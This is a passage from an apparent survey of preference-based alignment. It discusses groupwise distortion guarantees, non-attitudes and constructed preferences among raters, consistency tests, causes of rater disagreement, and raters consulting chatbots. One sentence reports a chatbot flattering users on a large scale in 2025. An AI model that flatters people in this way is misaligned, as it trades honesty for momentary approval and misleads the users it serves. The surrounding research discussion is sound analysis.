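If the chatbot knows who is asking, it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Giving the grant information only to low-income students would help the 20% without bothering the 80%, raising the average gain from 1.2 units to 2. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop this idea for chatbots with information about their users, such as account settings or memories of earlier conversations.

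Their aim is a low distortion within every group that the developer lists, measured against the best single policy for that group. Running Nash learning separately for each group would work if the groups didn't overlap. But a low-income student may also be a veteran and a parent, and can receive only one answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of memberships would require up to 1,024 policies for ten groups, with very little data for most of them. The algorithm, called groupwise learning from human feedback, avoids this as follows:

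1. It keeps a lottery over answers and a weight for each group.
2. When a user arrives, it combines the lotteries of all the groups that the user belongs to, according to their weights and learning rates.
3. The user compares two answers.
4. For each of the user's groups, the algorithm shifts the lottery toward the winner, and raises the group's weight if its lottery would have done better than the combined one.
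5. After the last comparison, it averages the policies from all the rounds.

With enough comparisons, the distortion in every listed group is no worse than the bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population, which is 2.53 at $\beta = 5$. The data required grows only slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest one. Brodkey and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case, because the groups might be unrelated to what people want. But if a group's members share a favorite answer and the limit on drift permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Low-income students who all want to hear about grants would be such a group. Bounding the distortion in every group is a stronger aim than that of MaxMin-RLHF, which concentrates on whichever group fares worst.

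To test the algorithm, Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, generated one comparison per person for training, and measured the results on held-out people. Across six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, the algorithm's average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population and 1.12 for serving the four coffees with equal probability. For the worst-off group, a population-wide vote was therefore worse than random choice, even though it did better on average across everyone.

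The simulated drinkers in this test always chose the coffee they had rated higher. The theory guarantees nothing in that case, so distortions this close to 1 are some evidence that the worst cases are pessimistic. At $\beta = 4$, the worst-group figures were similar: 1.09 for the new algorithm and 1.27 for Nash learning. However, opinions of four coffees are an easy test, since nobody has a strong need for any one of them. The researchers also chose the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and they describe the study as exploratory. A second test, with six answers to why the sky is blue, gave 1.07 for the new algorithm and 1.36 for Nash learning, but a language model playing sixteen personas supplied the ratings.

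For the method to work in the grant example, the developer must think to group users by income, and the chatbot must have or infer each user's income, both when it collects comparisons and when it answers. Some students would reasonably prefer not to disclose their income. If nobody lists income groups, the students who need grants are covered only by the guarantee for the whole population, which a chatbot can meet without ever mentioning grants.

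## The view that a rating is not yet a value

Error theorists, pluralists and voting theorists disagree about what to do with the 3–2 split over the necklace answers, but they usually assume that all five raters had an opinion. A rater who has never thought about gift jewelry and picked the long answer because the task required a choice still counts as one vote for it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out what a rating measures before deciding how to combine it with others. A better voting rule doesn't help if many of the voters are guessing, and a personal reward model can't learn a stable preference from someone who doesn't have one.

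Ratings work reasonably well when raters understand the question the same way, already have views about it, and can express those views through the interface. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one meet these conditions. They are less confident about political neutrality, harm, emotional support and controversial advice.

### Answers without opinions

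Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, examined how the same Americans answered the same political questions years apart. On some issues, their answers changed so much that they looked almost random. Ordinary changes of mind were an unlikely explanation, because the totals hardly moved, and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If opinions had been drifting, the answers should have matched less well over the longer gap.

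Converse found that such data could be explained by an extreme model in which some people have an opinion and never change it, and the rest have none and pick a side at random each time. He later called the second group's answers non-attitudes. Suppose that 25% of people switch sides on a yes-or-no question between two interviews. Guessers switch half the time, so 50% of people must be guessing. Half of these guessers, or 25% of all people, give the same answer twice by chance. They make up a third of the 75% who look consistent, so answering the same way twice is weak evidence of an opinion.

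People without opinions answer anyway because they want to cooperate or don't want to seem ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. Political scientists still argue about how much of the public Converse's account describes, and raters have an easier task than his respondents because they have two actual texts in front of them. But many rating tasks offer no way to decline. Even when MultiPref raters choose the tie option, they may think the answers are equally good or may not care.

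### Preferences built on the spot

Other people have some basis for a preference but work it out only when someone asks. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, drew this conclusion partly from preference reversals, in which equivalent ways of asking produce different orderings. For example, people may choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher score when rating each on a scale. Slovic asked in what sense a preference exists if its direction depends on the method of asking. Reversals complicate turning scores into comparisons, as Zhang and colleagues did with HelpSteer2. Subtracting one score from the other shows which answer a rater scored higher, but the rater might have picked the other answer in a direct comparison.

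Wording also affects what people choose, as when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate. One explanation is that a person holds many considerations about a topic and answers from whichever ones come to mind. A rater who has just read ten long answers may find the short necklace answer refreshing, but on another day may notice how little it says. Both reactions are real, but neither is a settled preference for short or long answers. Simon and colleagues (2008) report a comparison common in this field, that constructing a preference is more like architecture than archaeology.

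### One word with several meanings

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their father has died. One answer explains how to register the death, and the other offers comfort. If raters are asked which is more helpful, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and choose the first, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and chooses the second. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Anthropic's 2022 raters could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so their comparisons may often mix judgments of different qualities.

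Ghafouri and colleagues would treat raters' differences over meaning as a fault in the question and their differences in values as a reason to consider personalization. This distinction is not always clear. A rater who thinks a bereaved person needs comfort more than paperwork understands the word "helpful" and is expressing a view about what matters. A developer could increase agreement by defining "helpful" as "informative", but the ratings would no longer reflect that view.

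### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types and propose a different treatment for each. The types can overlap, and the strength of a preference is a matter of degree.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | Wildly different scores for the same routine greeting | Exclude it or give it less weight |
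| Constructed preference | A judgment that depends on what the rater happens to notice | A neutral reply about a celebrity seems balanced one day and evasive the next | Improve the way of asking, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the rating process | A high score for a reply that only repeats the user's question | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not fully formed | A stable objection to swearing | Train on it, using pluralistic methods where people differ |

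The treatments matter most to developers who want to preserve disagreement. Suppose 30% of raters guess and the rest prefer the long necklace answer by 80–20. The recorded vote will be about 71–29. A majority label will still favor the long answer, but a pairwise calibrated set of reward functions will give the short answer 29% of the weight, even though only 20% of people with an opinion prefer it. If everyone guesses, the vote will split about evenly, and the set will represent two opposing groups that don't exist.

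### Testing raters against themselves

To tell the types apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose putting the same question to a rater under different conditions. Let $a_n(x,c)$ be rater $n$'s answer to item $x$ under condition $c$. The rater's consistency over a set of items $X$ is

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[a_n(x,c_1)=a_n(x,c_2)\big]$$

or simply the share of items on which the two answers match. On a scale from 0 to 100, a developer can count scores within 15 points of each other as a match. This formula covers three of the four tests:

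- *Over time*: the rater judges the same item again later. In a two-way choice, a match rate near 50% suggests non-attitudes.
- *Across wordings*: the developer rephrases the item without changing its meaning. Low consistency suggests constructed preferences.
- *Across orders*: the two answers swap places. Someone who always clicks the first answer may look perfectly consistent over time, but will score zero here.

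In the fourth test, the developer measures the correlation between a rater's answers to several questions about the same value, such as respect for privacy. A person with a coherent position on that value should answer the questions in related ways. A low correlation could mean that the rater has no position or is still forming one.

Unlike the Dawid-Skene method, these tests don't penalize anyone for being in the minority. The two raters who objected to swearing in the 20 jokes will pass and keep their full weight, as long as they object every time.

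However, the tests can't detect a rater who consistently gives "helpful" an unexpected meaning. Someone who takes it to mean "informative" will choose the answer about registering the death today and next month, whether it appears on the left or the right, and however the bereaved person phrases the message. They will also answer related questions about helpfulness consistently. Every test compares a rater's answers only with their other answers, so it can't reveal a misunderstanding that affects them all in the same way. The answers express genuine preferences, but about something other than what the developer meant to measure.

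Detecting this requires other evidence. Developers can interview raters about how they understood the instructions, or look for items on which groups disagree even though they agree on other items measuring the same quality. They could also ask the same people which answer is more *informative*. A rater who always picks the same answer for both questions probably treats the words as synonyms.

Distinguishing a weak preference from a guess is also harder than the 50% threshold suggests. Someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A rater would have to judge about 64 pairs twice for that rate to differ from guessing by two standard errors. Few preference datasets repeat any items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adding a small set of repeats, which would be inexpensive and large enough to reveal widespread inconsistency, but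 too small to classify each rater.

### The reasons behind a choice

Even a stable preference may be a poor stand-in for a value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference contains too little information to stand in for a value, because it shows that someone ranks one option above another but not why. Values such as honesty, humor and health have much more content, because applying them involves describing a situation as well as judging it.

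Suppose two raters prefer a chatbot's refusal to an answer about picking locks. One thinks the information is dangerous, and the other thinks the answer is wrong and would damage the lock. Their votes are identical, but they will disagree about a correct answer to the same question. A reward model trained on the votes has to generalize to new cases without data on which reason was behind each vote. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) raises the related problem that training treats feedback the same way whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

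Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, judges how much each standard matters in that situation, and then decides. A pairwise comparison records only the decision. Low-rank reward models recover something like the first two stages, but they give each person fixed weights, even though the same person may want detailed answers from a chatbot when planning a trip and short ones when cooking.

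Sometimes people can't weigh their standards against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the two were equal, a slightly higher income in the second country would make it preferable, but it may make no difference to this person. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this, since any two scores are either equal or ordered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work well enough for buying groceries or solving homework problems, where people readily trade one standard for another.

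Ratings also depend on the role a system is expected to play. Raters usually judge how well a response follows instructions or avoids harm, not how much they would enjoy it, and someone who loves malicious gossip may still mark a chatbot down for producing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF already trains systems toward standards for a good assistant, even though developers describe those standards as human preferences. They think this is the right aim, and that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, puts the person's values ahead of a momentary request when the two conflict, and refuses to harm others. They treat preferences as evidence about these standards and about each user, not as the target of training.

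### What people pick, endorse and accept as fair

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a hypothetical survey to show that people's answers about a chatbot depend on the question. Most people might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. The same people may answer differently when asked whether the chatbot *should* write the stories, once they consider the law and the authors, so a developer can't settle that question by adding up answers about expected enjoyment.

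Reflection and better information can bring a choice closer to a person's values. People may pick flattery in the moment and regret it later, a problem OpenAI encountered on a large scale with GPT-4o in 2025. A developer could therefore aim for what users would want if they knew more and thought longer. This works when people learn something about the world or about their own desires, but some changes of mind are not corrections. People lower their hopes under oppression, become addicted, or take up a new way of life, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not think the later preferences are necessarily better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system judged only by satisfied preferences could succeed by shaping what people want.

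Fairness is a separate test. Even if every reader still wanted the stories after careful thought, the original writers could object that the chatbot copies their work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving copyright holders a veto, on the principle that people should be able to reject uses of their work when they have good reason to object. More generally, they want the people whom a system affects to negotiate standards for it that they can accept despite their different values. A reader could then still prefer the stories but accept a rule against them.

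### What inconsistent ratings can still tell a developer

Defenders of current practice can reply that a preference doesn't have to be stable to be useful. If a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, a Bradley-Terry model can represent this as a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such answers can be reasonable when the variation comes from legitimate considerations. It is less reasonable when the answers depend on wording or position, because the model shouldn't learn those effects.

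Purely random answers also do limited damage to majority labels. In a population that prefers A by 80–20, the majority of five raters will choose A 94% of the time. If 30% of the population answers at random, the figure falls to 85%, and adding more raters would recover most of the loss.

A more technical reply is that richer noise models can absorb the inconsistency. One version gives each rater a reliability $\lambda_n$:

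$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\lambda_n\,(r(A)-r(B))\big)$$

A rater who always guesses gets a $\lambda_n$ near zero, so their votes have almost no influence on the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the four types need different treatments rather than different settings of one parameter. They also found that less consistent raters tended to judge prompts less harmful, and that removing these raters reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

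If each person rates each item only once, the noise model also shares a weakness with Dawid-Skene, because a careful dissenter can look like a guesser. Repeated ratings would help to tell the two apart by showing how consistent each person is. A richer model is therefore a good way to use that data, but it can't replace it.

### Who decides what people value

The most difficult objection concerns who has the power to decide what a person values. A rating is at least something a person actually did. Anyone who discounts it in favor of what the person really values has to decide what that is, and the person may disagree. This problem begins when researchers classify ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences partly by whether the content gives a plausible basis for a preference, and someone has to judge what is plausible. A researcher may see nothing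 in a greeting to have an opinion about, while a rater may find it warm one day and irritating another.

Claims about reflection leave even more room for interpretation. A company could defend almost any unpopular behavior by saying that users would endorse it if they thought longer. Actual agreement is easier to check, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also allow standards that people *would* agree to, since negotiating every detail is impractical. Whoever imagines this hypothetical negotiation can strongly influence its outcome.

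Coyne warns that leaving decisions to designers risks elitism and paternalism. It would be worse if designers presented their own choices as the judgment of experts or the public. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering" because it seems to shift the blame for harm away from the people who kept control. But ratings don't remove this power, because developers still influence the results by writing the instructions, choosing the raters and selecting the answers to compare.

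Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share the worry about concentrated power. They oppose building a single AI system to satisfy humanity's combined preferences, partly because they expect "a tyranny of creator values". They prefer many systems, each with standards suited to its role, and they think people can agree on such standards more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. This would not limit developers' power if developers alone set the standards, so the people affected need real influence over those standards, whether through public input on written principles or through bodies with authority over the developers.

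## How much rater disagreement is error, taste or conviction?

Suppose the two raters who preferred the short necklace answer see the same pair again next month. If they pick the long answer and say they misread it the first time, the original 3–2 split was partly error. If they pick the short one again because long answers annoy them, the disagreement was taste. They may also have no opinion and choose at random both times. On other questions, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock, a rater may have a conviction, meaning a stable view about what the system should tell everyone.

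Three views imply different mixtures of error, taste and conviction: the error view, the view that disagreement is information about people, and the view that a rating is not yet a value. The voting view implies no particular mixture. Some of the evidence compares different raters' ratings of the same item, and some compares ratings by the same rater.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues worked with the creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to release the individual ratings. They then looked for pairs with "diverging preferences", where raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs qualified, which fits the low kappas for both datasets. MultiPref used 189 raters from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 US-based raters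 from Scale AI, a data-labeling company.

Error alone could produce these rates, so they don't measure how much people's tastes differ. Four raters who all wanted the same thing would split on 40% of pairs if each independently picked the wrong answer 12% of the time. In a simple two-way choice, an error rate of about 24% would produce MultiPref's kappa of 0.268. Neither error rate is implausible for tired people reading long answers.

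The researchers therefore read contested pairs and tried to work out why the raters had disagreed. They developed a list of causes from 100 pairs per dataset, and three of them labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Told to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt |
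| Length | 38% | 44% | The two necklace answers |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat, with more or less physics |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | One answer rejects physical discipline for pets and the other describes it |
| Capability | 4% | 4% | One answer declines to solve a garbled sum and the other tries |
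| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | A video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways to reject a prejudiced question |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% | Two dubious algorithms for a problem in number theory |

The columns add up to 161% and 162% because the average contested pair has about 1.6 causes of disagreement. For example, one rater may find an answer too long while another notices a mistake in it. The percentages are also imprecise because the samples are small. With 50 pairs, an observed 14% is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 26%.

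Zhang and colleagues conclude that personal preferences, not rater errors, cause most of the disagreement, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence more than 75% of it. The table is good evidence that contested pairs usually differ in ways that people could reasonably care about. It is weaker evidence about rater error, because its last row counts mistakes in the answers rather than mistakes by raters. That row includes cases where a rater missed a false statement, which is an error, and cases where a rater noticed it but thought it trivial, which is not.

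The coders had to infer the causes of disagreement from the answers, which don't show whether a rater misclicked or guessed. Almost any two answers also differ in length or format. If a rater had clicked the wrong button on the necklace pair, a coder would still have seen that one answer had 356 words and the other 53, and recorded a disagreement about length.

### Whether reward models notice

The standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained were about as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average 80% chance of winning on contested pairs and 79% on agreed pairs. When trained on every vote, it gave 66% and 67%. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding figures were 72% and 75% with majority labels, and 68% and 72% with every vote. The averages were higher still on MultiPref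 pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, at 82% with majority labels.

The researchers then trained a mean-and-spread reward model like that of Siththaranjan and colleagues, but theirs also learns from the strength of each preference. It treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one, and it is trained to match the share of raters who chose each label. Suppose A leads B by 0.4 on average. If the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5, about 1% of raters should strongly prefer A and almost nobody should strongly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, 29% should strongly prefer A and 17% should strongly prefer B, so strong votes on both sides are evidence of a wide spread.

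The researchers measured how often each model rated a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair. Random guessing would score 50%. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry models scored 46% with majority labels and 44% with every vote, while the new mean-and-spread model scored 62%. On HelpSteer2, the best distributional model scored 65%, compared with 48% or 49% for Bradley-Terry. The new model predicted which answer raters preferred about as well as Bradley-Terry did. The earlier distributional version scored 55% and 57%, and was much worse at predicting preferences. A developer who used even the best of these models to set aside contested pairs would also set aside many pairs that raters agreed on.

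AI judges similarly fail to register when raters disagree. One widely used judging prompt declared a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed ones. When one answer complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge favored compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues also used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. On 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge always scored compliance higher. A developer whose policy is to refuse whenever some users would object will therefore lose points when its chatbot follows that policy.

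### The same rater, twice

In each of two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings given by the same person. In PRISM (2024), people converse with chatbots and score the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms (2026), 100 raters scored how harmful 150 prompts were from 0 to 100, giving 15,000 ratings in total. PluriHarms targets prompts that people disagree about, so it can't show how common disagreement is on ordinary requests.

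Neither dataset was designed to repeat items, so the researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Both figures need careful reading. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical replies, and in the other 71 the rater may simply have liked one reply better. A robustness check in the same paper gives an inconsistency rate of 54.9% among 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. The published average difference of 23.7 points is also hard to reconcile with the lower rate. Even if every "consistent" pair had differed by nearly 15 points, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have had to differ by about 59 on average, but the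 ones the researchers examined closely differed by 35.

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words and that the other four did not. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks for students' personal details, which they considered more harmful. The 35.7% figure counts any large difference in harm scores as inconsistent, even when the rater scored the worse prompt higher, in line with the researchers' judgment. The paper's more detailed tables imply that this happened in about 106 of the 240 cases. The researchers' narrower count, 11.6%, is more informative. It includes only differences of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between the others.

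On the three equivalent pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a similar request about "boron levels" and shutdown mechanisms. The first request averaged 15 points higher across all raters, so perhaps people saw a real difference between the two. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is clearer evidence of inconsistency. Its averages were nearly identical (48 and 49) because individual changes in both directions canceled out, but 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart.

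### Forty-four identical items

The strictest comparison in PRISM uses 44 cases in which a rater had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and then 15 to a correct explanation of whether one can bury a geocache.

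These cases show that some raters give very different scores to the same text. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected cases with inconsistent scores and left out identical items that raters had scored alike. The researchers also didn't match the earlier conversation, which could have made the same greeting seem charming in one case and useless in another.

Another problem with the sorting is that the researchers judged partly by whether a preference was plausible, so it isn't surprising that they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They classed none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative tasks that way. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and the researchers attributed three of those to constructed preferences. These results give little support to the concern that raters lack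 opinions on the questions that matter most for alignment, since the people in this sample who seemed to have no opinion were mostly rating small talk and facts.

### Does removing inconsistent raters change the labels?

The 18.6% of harm labels that flipped when Ghafouri and colleagues removed less consistent raters come from a separate analysis of PluriHarms, which does not use repeated or equivalent items. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers calculated, for each rater and theme,

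$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected for random prompts that they rated}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how widely the person's scores varied. Most raters' ratios were below 1, which is some evidence that they had coherent views.

A high ratio could come from guessing or from careful reading. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about self-injury a 90, while another gives 20 to a question about avoiding the risks and 90 to a request for methods. The second rater has the higher ratio, even though the researchers consider a stated safety purpose a reason for a lower harm score. They found that raters with low ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and they interpret this as a sign that inconsistency biases labels toward permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that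 strict raters judge prompts by topic, while lenient raters pay attention to the details of each request.

The number of reversals is also uncertain. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters reversed 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The published figure may be the sum of the two, which is 28, or 18.7%. A random half of the raters would presumably reverse some labels too, since the dataset concentrates on prompts that divide people, but the researchers compared each half only with the full pool.

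Their more useful finding is that age, education, politics and other recorded traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, while the theme explained several times as much as the individual rater did. If inconsistency depends mostly on the topic, a method like Dawid-Skene that assigns each rater one overall reliability will miss most of it. Nobody has yet shown that removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as an open question.

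### Studies that repeat the same items

A better test is to show people the same pair again on purpose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of whether people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to their own earlier questions, one written with personal memories and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

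Even the slight preferences were probably more than guesses. Participants could also say that two answers were about the same, and did so in 18% of the study's judgments. Someone who guessed, but chose that option equally often, would pick the same side again only about 41% of the time. But with 29 slight preferences from at most ten people, the true rate of repeating a slight preference could plausibly be that low. The researchers tested their reward models only on the stronger preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgments.

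Raters were steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which studied how similar language models' answers are. When raters saw a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, their scores on a five-point scale moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. Different raters agreed much less, with correlations of 0.69 for form, 0.47 overall and 0.45 for meaning. This is what we would expect if people had stable but different standards. However, judging similarity is a different task from choosing a favorite, and averages can hide a few large changes.

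When rules determine the label, people can repeat their decisions almost perfectly. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the author labeled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and later came across 64 of the same word sequences again. The repeated decisions matched 99–100% of the time, which the author calls an upper bound because formulaic phrases are the easiest to label consistently. The gap between 99% for grammar and 68% for chatbot answers suggests that most of the instability in preferences isn't caused by clicking mistakes. However, grammar experts working on their own project are probably more careful than paid participants.

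Group averages can be reliable even if individuals are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human ratings into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The two sets had a reliability of about 0.97. This can reassure a developer who only needs to know which placement people like better on average, but it doesn't show whether individuals have stable preferences. If everyone chose A on a whim 60% of the time, two large halves would match just as closely as if 60% of people always wanted A and 40% always wanted B.

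### Raters who ask an AI

Some raters may paste the question into a chatbot and copy its answer. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts, and estimated from their keystrokes and summaries that 33–46% had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found a rate of about 30% on another summarization task. Asking workers not to use AI, and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

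Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the others had probably missed them. The same paper cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted to using language models for open-ended questions, and concludes that nobody can yet reliably detect such answers. (Nine of the surveyed researchers said that they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

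All these figures come from writing tasks, and Veselovsky and colleagues doubt that theirs carries over to tasks less suited to language models. Clicking on one of two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less reason to cheat, although reading two long answers is still work. If many raters did consult the same chatbot, they would agree with one another and probably with their own earlier ratings. Kappas and repeat-test results would then improve even though the ratings reflected less human judgment.

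Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, proposes treating too much stability as a warning sign. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the role of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently, while language models were more consistent from run to run. One reader of three myths is too little evidence to show how stable a human rater should be, and a developer who applied the proposal would risk rejecting people who are sure of their views.

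### How the findings fit together

The Zhang and Ghafouri findings are compatible, although one group attributes most disagreement to personal preference and the other doubts that many ratings express a preference at all. The coders in the first study identified the probable reason for a choice, while the repeat comparisons test whether the rater would make the same choice again. A rater can choose a response for its length without having a stable preference about length.

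The figure of over 75% therefore can't be the share of disagreement that comes from stable taste, and no existing dataset supports an exact breakdown. The evidence suggests that in everyday chat data, people disagree most often about length, format and style, though their preferences about these are often weak. Convictions are more likely in disputes over safety and refusals, which appear often in MultiPref and hardly at all in HelpSteer2, so the share of disagreement that comes from conviction depends on which prompts the developer includes. Missed factual errors also cause some disagreement, though apparently less, and the share from slips and guesses is unknown.

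### A study that would separate them

Separating these causes requires several raters per pair who each judge it more than once. Let $q$ be the chance that a particular rater picks the long answer on any one occasion, and let $m$ be the average of $q$ over all raters. Two different raters agree with probability $B = m^2 + (1-m)^2$. A rater agrees with their own earlier choice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and $W$ is the average of this over all raters. Subtracting one from the other gives

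$$W - B = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

so the gap measures how much people differ in their lasting tendencies. The total disagreement between raters splits into two parts:

$$1 - B = \underbrace{(1 - W)}_{\text{instability}} + \underbrace{(W - B)}_{\text{lasting differences}}$$

When raters split 60–40, two of them disagree 48% of the time. If everyone picks the long answer at random 60% of the time, $W$ is 52% and all of the disagreement comes from instability. If everyone always repeats their choice, $W$ is 100% and all of it comes from lasting differences between raters. If $W$ is 80%, instability accounts for 20 of the 48 points and lasting differences for 28. On any one task, $W$ can't be lower than $B$ as long as a rater's first choice doesn't affect the second. It is worrying, then, that participants in the memory study repeated only 68% of their choices, when InstructGPT's raters agreed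 with *each other* about 73% of the time. The tasks and answer options were different, but instability of that size could explain much of ordinary disagreement.

This calculation can't distinguish taste from conviction, or either one from a mistake that a rater makes every time. For that, raters would have to explain themselves. A study could work as follows:

1. Draw 500 pairs at random from ordinary data, including factual questions and refusals, without selecting for disagreement.
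2. Have ten people judge each pair, with separate options for "equally good" and "no opinion".
3. Ask the same people again two weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order.
4. After the second choice, ask for the main reason, and whether other users should get the same answer or whichever one they like.
5. Show raters any factual errors in the answers, and let them revise their choice.

Raters give their reasons last because having to give one could change their choice. Choosing from a short list, or talking to an interviewer, would leave less room for AI-written explanations than a text box. A rater who changes sides in step 5 had missed an error. One who repeats a choice but is happy for others to get the other answer has a taste, and one who wants the same answer for everyone has a conviction. If the error view is right, lasting differences should be small or mostly disappear once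 raters see the corrections. If many ratings are non-attitudes, raters should often choose "no opinion" and $W$ should be close to $B$.

The two rounds would produce 10,000 ratings. At 50 cents each, the rate in Ghafouri and colleagues' budget example, the ratings would cost $5,000, not including the collection of reasons. For routine data collection, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. That would be enough to estimate $W$ for a whole dataset, and comparing $W$ with $B$ on the same items would give developers a rough idea of how much of the raters' disagreement is worth modeling.

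## How often majority labels go wrong, and for whom

Lasting disagreement doesn't by itself make a majority label wrong. If three of five raters will always prefer the long necklace answer, "A wins" may be a fair summary of their views. But a majority label can misrepresent people in at least four ways:

- Most raters overrule the people whom the output affects.
- The raters are unlike the people they stand in for, so even a unanimous vote can give the wrong label.
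- Raters find several answers acceptable, but the label keeps only one.
- The developer never shows raters the answer they would have preferred.

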